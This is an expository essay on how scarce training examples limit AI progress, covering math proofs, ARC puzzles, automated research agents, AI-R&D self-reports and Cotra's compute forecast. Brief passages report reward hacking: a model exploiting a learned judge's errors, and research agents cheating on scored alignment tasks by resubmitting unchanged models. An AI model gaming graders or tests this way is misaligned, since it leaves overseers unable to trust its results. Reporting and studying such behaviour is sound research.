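The results for written proofs are encouraging. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had achieved perfect scores at the IMO, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its solutions, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. So a model can write a proof that satisfies a human examiner without a machine to check each step, though the companies may well have used another model as the examiner during training.

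Scores fall well below those on the Putnam as problems get closer to research. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions right. A verifier doesn't guarantee success on such problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, which combines language models with AlphaProof, resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

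Outside mathematics, the gains are uneven. After training their model on a single mathematics problem, Wang and colleagues tested it on two sets of school science questions. Its score rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easier set and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the harder one. Training on all 1,209 mathematics problems instead lowered the first score to 42.2% and left the second about the same. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found larger benefits in physics, chemistry and biology from training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem. But all these questions have definite answers, which makes them similar to the training task.

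DeepSeek's figures allow a comparison with tasks that have no automatic check for correctness. One round of reinforcement learning, aimed mainly at reasoning, raised R1's AIME score from 59% to 74%. On two tests of how well a model responds to general requests, the same round raised one score from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowered the other from 77.0 to 73.2. Both scores rose greatly only in the last round, when DeepSeek added general requests and a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The first score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and the second from 75.6 to 92.3.

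A learned judge of this kind extends reinforcement learning to almost any task, but it is much easier to fool than Lean. DeepSeek used its judge for only the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the judge's mistakes when trained with it for longer. The judge must also be trained on examples of people choosing between answers, which are hard to collect for work that few people can assess.

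Programming has the same difficulty wherever the tests leave something out. In 2025 the research organisation METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real software projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. Reviewers found missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. Models have become far better programmers since then, and a company could write automatic checks for some of those faults, but it would be harder to write one for whether the next programmer will understand the code.

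## ARC puzzles: rules learned from a handful of examples

Models became good at mathematics through millions of checked attempts. A puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) comes with only two to six examples of its rule, and each puzzle has a different rule. ARC's designer made the examples scarce to find out which learners could work out a rule from so few.

### A puzzle and its rule

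Each example is a pair of coloured grids. The solver works out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then does the same to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Here is a small invented puzzle, in which 0 is an empty cell and the other digits stand for colours:

```
Example 1          Example 2          New grid
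0 3 0    0 0 0     4 0 0    0 0 0     0 8 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 0 6 →  4 0 0     0 8 5 →  ? ? ?
2 0 0    2 3 0     4 0 0    4 0 6     1 0 0    ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule could be that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. The second example rules this out, because the upper 4 stops on top of the lower one. The cells are falling, so the answer has an empty top row, then 0 8 0, then 1 8 5. A solver usually gets two guesses, and a guess fails if any cell is wrong.

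Real puzzles are harder. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) shows one in which the solver has to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

By the counting argument, a learner can succeed with so few examples because each one can carry a lot of information, up to 332 bits for a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours. If a wrong rule has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing an example's whole output, only about one wrong rule in a billion will fit three examples. For a solver choosing among a million candidates, the chance that any wrong rule fits all three is then roughly 0.1%.

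It takes only 20 bits to specify one of a million candidates. That is two or three characters of ordinary computer code, but a four-word instruction, such as "coloured cells fall down", in a language of 32 well-chosen words. The solver therefore needs to start with something like that language.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, who worked at Google at the time, introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can always buy more skill with more training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

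intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

The average covers tasks the system has learned to do well. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has taken in since. Chollet defined all three quantities using program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly. ARC is designed to keep the denominator small and equal for everyone. The puzzles should need only what a young child knows about objects, counting and simple geometry, and each should have a rule the solver hasn't practised.

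*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes Chollet's judgement that ARC did not "appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique". Most AI methods scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since made two harder versions, including ARC-AGI-2 (2025), whose rules combine several steps.

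ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without stated rules or goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the change by noting that people in the real world usually have to seek out information rather than receive it passively. In one game, one control rotates a bucket, another pours paint, and the player has to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified both controls by its sixth move but never combined them by lining up the bucket before pouring.

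### Training on a single puzzle

Liao and Gu's method, CompressARC, trains a new network on each puzzle, using only that puzzle. Liao and Gu treat the puzzle as a compression problem, where the aim is to find the shortest program that prints all the puzzle's grids. The program may print anything for the blank grid. A program that applies the puzzle's rule can be shorter than one that stores every cell, and it will fill in the blank grid by the same rule.

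Since nobody can search through all possible programs, CompressARC searches a restricted family built around a neural network.

1. A network with 76,000 random weights receives random numbers and returns a probability for each colour in every cell, including the cells of the missing answer.
2. A computer estimates the length of the description as the bits needed to specify the input numbers plus the bits needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing.
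3. Training adjusts the weights, and the distribution from which the input numbers come, to make the total shorter. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, the network's prediction for the missing grid is the answer.

Description length changes in jumps, which kept Abudy and colleagues from using it in ordinary training. CompressARC avoids these jumps by making the message partly random and using its expected length, which changes smoothly.

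CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. An ordinary image network that also saw only the target puzzle solved 0.75%.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the network could hold about 270,000 bits. Three pairs of ten-by-ten grids and a new input come to about 2,300 bits, so it had room to memorise the puzzle more than a hundred times over. It often found the rule instead, largely because of its design. The network treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike unless a puzzle requires otherwise, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a shape by one cell. Liao and Gu chose these features by studying hundreds of training puzzles, which is why a single puzzle was enough for the network.

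The result shows that a network can find some rules from a few examples without pretraining, provided its prior fits the puzzles. It doesn't measure the neural length of an ARC rule, because the total that CompressARC minimises leaves out the bits needed to write down the weights.

### Small networks that repeat their steps

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) used more puzzles but still a very small network. Its Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights in two layers and trains from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. The network keeps a draft answer and working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses the notes to revise the draft. It can repeat this process for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the draft with the right answer after each round, so the network learns to improve an answer rather than produce it in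 one step.

The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier design with 27 million weights, had scored 40% and 5%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau used difficult Sudoku puzzles to test the reasons for the improvement, with 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing. The two-layer network solved 87.4%, while a four-layer network that repeated its layers about half as often solved 79.5%. Reusing a few layers gives a network some of the advantage that programs have over circuits, and also reduces its capacity to memorise the 1,000 training examples.

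The evidence from ARC is more mixed. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an independent analysis of the earlier design, which found that the rounds of revision raised its score from 19% to 39%, while the repeated steps within each round raised it only from 35.7% to 39%.

Other small networks have done better since. Cognizant trained one with 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data in a few hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports 7% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network that cost less than a dollar to train and test. All three networks scored less than a quarter as much on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde points out that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. The networks had apparently learned a set of familiar steps, which helped less when the rules combined those steps in new ways.

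### How frontier scores rose

Large general-purpose models overtook the small networks. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models scored about 3% in May 2025, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026. OpenAI's own September 2026 table lists 95.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that untrained people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

The yearly contest is a stricter test because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. The winning ARC-AGI-2 score was 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in December 2026 and that three other teams also passed 85%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures.

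Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a player takes. For each completed level,

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human number of actions comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Someone who takes 25% more actions than that player scores only 64%, so a typical player would not get full marks either. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI at five times the human number, so any level it completed would earn at least 4% of that level's full marks. Later levels carry more weight. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, so with that limit, the levels it completed made up less than a tenth of the total weight.

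| Date (2026) | Model | Standard test | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

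ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The standard scores allow a fairer comparison between companies, but they may understate what a model can do in normal use. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so at least by that measure, it learned the games as quickly as people do.

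### New rules or well-practised ones

The rise may have happened because models became better at working out new rules from little evidence, or because companies trained them on so many similar puzzles that few ARC rules are new to them.

ARC puzzles are easy to generate. Once someone has written a rule as a program, a computer can apply it to any number of random grids to produce puzzles with correct answers. In 2024, Li and colleagues had language models write variations on fewer than two hundred hand-written puzzle programs, which produced several hundred thousand new puzzles. A system trained on these solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, also relied heavily on machine-generated puzzles.

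Large models have had at least some practice too. In testing, they receive the grids as digits, but ARC Prize (2025) noticed that one model's reasoning mentioned the colours ARC assigns to those digits, though nobody had told it what they were. The model must have seen ARC data before. ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles for people to use, so this is no sign of cheating, but the model had more experience of such puzzles than the handful of examples in front of it.

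The best evidence that a model was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 comes from a different set of games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The model also played Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

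Practice can't be the whole explanation. ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden, so a model can't have memorised them, and general familiarity with games wasn't enough earlier in 2026. In the runs that the paint-bucket example comes from, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted their actions on the wrong rules. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and using them to plan.

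GPT-5.6 Sol provides a cleaner test, because its weights stayed the same while its score changed. In the official test, the software discarded its reasoning after every action, and it scored 7.8%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the model then completed all six levels of the paint-bucket game, where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. More practice on similar games can't account for that difference. The model did better because it could use what it had worked out earlier in the same game. (The two scores differ by a factor of almost five, so OpenAI presumably measured its threefold gain from a higher starting point.)

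A low cost per task is weak evidence that a system learns efficiently, because a strong prior can also lower the cost. GPT-6 Astra's results do seem to link efficient learning with lower cost. On the standard test, it scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for $48,090 at the medium one, because better reasoning let it finish in fewer actions. But *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It searches for the short programs that best compress the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. Its cost excludes the work of writing those detectors, just as GPT-6 Astra's excludes its training.

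Some of the prior knowledge that helps with ARC is visual. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as turning one picture into another. They trained a standard image network only on ARC data, then briefly on each test puzzle's examples. Combining several versions of the network gave a score of 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. People see at a glance that some cells form a square, while a language model has to infer this from rows of digits. Dubey and colleagues found that people slow down greatly when a game hides such visual cues. Some of the early gap between people and models on ARC may therefore have come from differences in how they perceived the grids rather than in how well they learned the rules.

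The two explanations are compatible. In terms of conditional description length, practice on many puzzles gives a model a vocabulary for describing rules, so the examples need to supply only the few bits that pick out one rule. The published scores can't show how much each explanation contributes, because Chollet's formula penalizes past experience and companies don't disclose how many similar puzzles their models have seen. GPT-6 Astra matches people in actions per game, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its prior experience was comparable to theirs.

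The scarcity argument depends less on where the prior comes from than on whether someone can supply it. For ARC, people could supply it because computers can generate related puzzles and check the answers. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. It is much less obvious how to mass-produce practice for such tasks.

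## Research and long projects: few examples of success

Research depends on new ideas and has few of the features that made it easy to get practice in games, mathematics and ARC puzzles. A project can take months, researchers leave most of their thinking unrecorded, and experts often disagree about whether a project succeeded. If a shortage of examples blocks the learning of any important skill, that skill is most likely research.

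### One result a year

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model day and night for a year. The copies finish about 52.6 million attempts if each task takes ten minutes, but only 1,000 if each takes a year. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each pass-or-fail result carries about 0.08 bits on average, so the year-long tasks supply about 80 bits in total, as much as ten characters of plain text.

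More computers would allow more attempts at once but wouldn't shorten the wait for their results. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, because a model has to learn from one batch of attempts before it can make better ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, which would take 72 days if each round lasted ten minutes and 10,400 years if each lasted a year.

A machine may need far less than a year to do work that takes a person a year, because it reads and writes quickly, but it still has to wait for its experiments. The final result also shows little about which decisions led to it. A researcher who makes ten important choices a week makes about 500 in a year, and knowing only whether the project succeeded provides at most one bit of information about all of them combined.

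People make up for having few examples of success by learning from what happens along the way, such as a puzzling graph or a colleague's objection, but they write down little of it. A published paper usually presents the approach that worked and leaves out the ones that were dropped, so a model that learns from papers gets few examples of people deciding to give up on an idea.

Peer review verdicts are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have reversed about half of the acceptances, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Those figures imply that each committee accepted about one paper in four. One committee's decision therefore provides only about 0.07 bits of information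 about the other's, compared with 0.81 bits if they always agreed.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise. They warn that automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Training that rewarded such work would reinforce the mistakes.

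### Hobson's claim about breakthroughs

The Occam bound supports Hobson's claim that breakthroughs in AI research are too few to learn from, provided the learner starts with no relevant knowledge. Even a generous list of 1,000 breakthroughs would guarantee learning a rule of only about 138 bits, allowing the rule to be wrong in one case out of ten and a 1% risk that learning fails.

Zoellner asked why research shouldn't count as self-play, since computers can simulate physics, software and fusion reactors. Hobson replied that human engineers look for designs that the simulation models accurately, while training pushes a network toward designs that break the simulation. He expected benchmarks in AI research to have the same weakness, because a program can do well on any one of them by using many special cases. Even a perfect simulation of a new theory of physics might not help, he said, because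 it could produce a complicated tangle of strings that nobody could identify as a proton or anything else.

No one has agreed on what would count as a breakthrough, so his claim is hard to test directly. The studies from 2026 mostly test whether AI can do good ordinary research, which should be easier. Their results depend heavily on whether the AI had a score to improve.

### Open questions

Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so an AI couldn't look up the answers. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web on its own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six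 days, $3,000 worth of model use, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The organisers stepped in only to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer wrote that "the experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand."

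The agents began well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. They tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, treated the failures as final, and settled for papers reporting that nothing had worked. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The agents' reviewing program never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers did later. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

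Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent used its whole budget in about two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The organisers had no access to Anthropic's strongest model, and some of them, as they disclose, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the rejections were clear, and the organisers have released the reviews and one agent-written paper so that others can judge.

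### Research with a score to improve

Agents running on the same model did much better when a computer could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the agents to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The work came partly from Anthropic, which makes the agents' model. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly chose a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others.

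For each of three to five tests, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had closed:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the n values of c by multiplying them and taking the nth root. A method that closes half the distance on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but scores zero here, so an agent had to improve on every test.

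On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to how well they did.

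Hobson had predicted that AI would return existing algorithms with small changes, and this describes much of what the agents did. Of their methods for reducing a model's habit of agreeing with users, 98% retrained the model on its own better answers, which builds on work published in 2023. But a language model asked to judge novelty rated the human ideas no higher, giving them 36 and 41 on two problems, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. Small changes to known methods, tested enough times against a good metric, beat what experienced people proposed without feedback.

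Hobson's concern about gamed benchmarks also had some basis. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

In a trial closer to commercial development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found some 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because agents could test far fewer ideas.

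### What the companies report

Companies report more progress in their own research, but outsiders can check little of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, the kind on which a learner would get the least reliable feedback. OpenAI also reports that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, and that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

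Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude didn't work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured. The index is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that Claude makes the important decisions, because a person may still choose the tasks.

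In November 2026, METR published a partly independent check based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as a research assistant. The estimate covers "well specified tasks", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it doesn't measure how much the models have improved at open-ended research.

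In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether poor research decisions were one of the bottlenecks.

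Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that the model made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate is far above the 1.9-fold increase in pace, and there are good reasons to distrust it. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Benchmarks are also imperfect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that they may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice.

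### Buying and building the missing data

AI companies have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Forethought thinks the companies may have to create training data for most parts of the research process, because skills learned through reinforcement learning on one part still transfer only modestly to others.

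One way to get more examples is to pay experts to demonstrate their work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's Project Mercury was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, at about one a week each. At that pace, a hundred bankers would produce roughly 5,000 examples a year. Chen and colleagues also pay their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, demonstrating a year-long research project of 2,000 hours would cost $300,000. The largest companies could afford to spend $300 million this way, but they would get only a thousand examples.

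Recording work that people are already doing is cheaper. Forethought suggests capturing researchers' screens. A company could also keep each correction someone makes to an agent's plan as an example of good judgement. AI companies employ the researchers whose work they want to automate, but a company that wanted to automate drug discovery would first have to persuade a laboratory to share such records.

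Companies can also get more information from each attempt by grading it with a rubric, a list of specific points to check. OpenAI worked with each paper's authors to write the rubrics for PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI can reproduce published research. The rubrics contain 8,316 items across 20 papers, so an attempt at one paper receives about 400 marks on average instead of a single verdict.

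In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model extract research goals and grading rubrics from published papers, then trained another model to write research plans that scored well on those rubrics. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine learning goals. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether the preferred plans would have led to better results.

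Simulated workplaces let a model practise whole jobs. Researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany in 2024. It imitates a small software firm, with shared files, a chat system and colleagues played by language models. Its 175 tasks took about 3,000 hours to create, or 17 hours each. TheAgentCompany is a test, but companies build similar environments for training. Reed cites an account by one supplier, Mechanize, of an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single weakness in a leading model. He doubts that this can work for business decisions, whose results depend on customers' preferences that no simulator contains.

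### Short skills or human judgement

One explanation for the recent progress is that long projects consist mostly of short tasks for which there is plenty of data, such as reading a paper, fixing a program or interpreting a graph. If so, agents should manage longer projects as they get better at these tasks. Another explanation is that agents have learned the engineering but still lack research judgement, which people supply when they choose the question, decide how to score the results and redirect the agent.

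The length of a project doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two much larger models, and the agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour at the same time. The work divided into separately scored trials, as a long proof divides into lemmas. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had about a week, but they made their worst decisions in the first ten hours, when they abandoned their most ambitious aims. Some of their other failures, such as forgetting the page limit, do seem to be effects of length.

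Chen and colleagues' agents did just as well without a human idea to start from, but they still relied on human judgement. People had already decided which kinds of misbehaviour mattered, chosen tests that measured them and banned the obvious shortcuts. In open-ended research, those decisions are a large part of the work. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between engineering and research in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of AI's role in its own development. By then, human code review had begun to limit the company's progress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

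Judgement may include short tasks that a model can learn from existing data. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models two research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models did no better than chance. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs from published papers, and given a tool for finding related work, was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. Hobson was therefore too pessimistic about this part of research, because the published record holds thousands of usable examples of it. The test doesn't cover inventing an idea or deciding when to abandon one.

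Models might also get practice by training on the verdicts of the reviewing program in Kirgis and colleagues' study. But the program reviewed only bad papers, so no one knows whether it would have identified a good one.

The evidence so far suggests that people still supply much of the judgement in open-ended research. Records of when people step in could test this. Suppose agents finish half of their six-hour tasks without help, and the need for help arises at a constant rate. They would then finish a 40-hour task without help about 1% of the time, because 0.5^(40/6) is about 0.01. If they needed help a tenth as often, that would rise to 63%. Better engineering should produce gains of this kind if long projects are mostly chains of short skills. But if judgement is the obstacle, people will still have to change the direction of the work, even when the code runs perfectly. OpenAI's post gives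 the share of tasks with interventions but doesn't separate corrections of faulty code from changes of direction.

Researchers could test whether the agents' main weakness is choosing what to pursue by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' study and letting an expert choose once a day among directions the agent proposes, without otherwise helping. If the reviewers then accepted the papers, choosing would have been the main weakness. If the reviewers still rejected the papers, the agents would also be failing to come up with good options or to carry them out.

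## What data needs imply for forecasts of general intelligence

A forecaster who believes that some skills have too few examples still has to estimate how long the shortage will delay general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to include a learner's need for examples in a forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she meant AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, then asked when somebody could afford it.

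### The price of experience

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of weights. K × P^α is the number of examples needed to train a model of that size, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. It is under a second for guessing the next word and could be years for running a company.

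Her central estimates were 10¹⁶ operations a second, about ten times her figure for the brain, and 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. A model of that size needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. At two different horizons, the cost is

32 seconds: 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

one year: 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Only the horizon has changed, and the cost has risen a millionfold. (Cotra gave each quantity a range of values, and her medians for the two cases were 10³¹ and 10³⁸.)

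At 32 seconds each, the examples the model would need add up to about 660 million years of experience, and at a year each, to 650 trillion years. Nobody could record that much. For the long horizon, Cotra imagined agents competing and cooperating over years of simulated time, in simulations running far faster than real time, with people supplying only a tiny share of the data. Her formula converts the number of examples into the computation required, on the assumption that somebody can supply them.

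She took long horizons seriously partly because she thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could design such a learning method by hand, and thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Comparing two learners requires waiting while both learn something, and in evolution, such comparisons took lifetimes of months or years. On this argument, efficient learning is itself a skill with slow and scarce feedback.

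Most training would mix short and long examples. Suppose a fraction q of them last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. With q = 0.8, the average example lasts 15 minutes, and only one in two million lasts 32 years. With q = 0.2, the average is 4.4 years, because 13% of the examples last 32 years. Cotra was very uncertain which value was closer to the truth, and she thought that different intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over dates.

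### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's median date was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, reports that she had moved it to 2040 by 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's help with AI research, gave 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced the assumptions in Davidson's model with measurements from Epoch AI, which moved the date to 2030.

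Most of the change came from the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods. The earlier forecasts had it growing 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's figures gave 10.7-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and expected better methods to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

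A simple extrapolation shows how growth and horizon interact. It starts from the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and sets no limit on spending.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Reaches 10³¹ FLOP (short horizon) | Reaches 10³⁸ FLOP (long horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2034 | 2047 |
| 10.7-fold | 2028 | 2035 |

With faster growth, a long horizon adds seven years to the forecast instead of thirteen. The retrospective concludes that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the high and low estimates cancelled out in Cotra's average. That is true of the average, but the seven-year difference still matters to anyone who believes in only one of the horizons.

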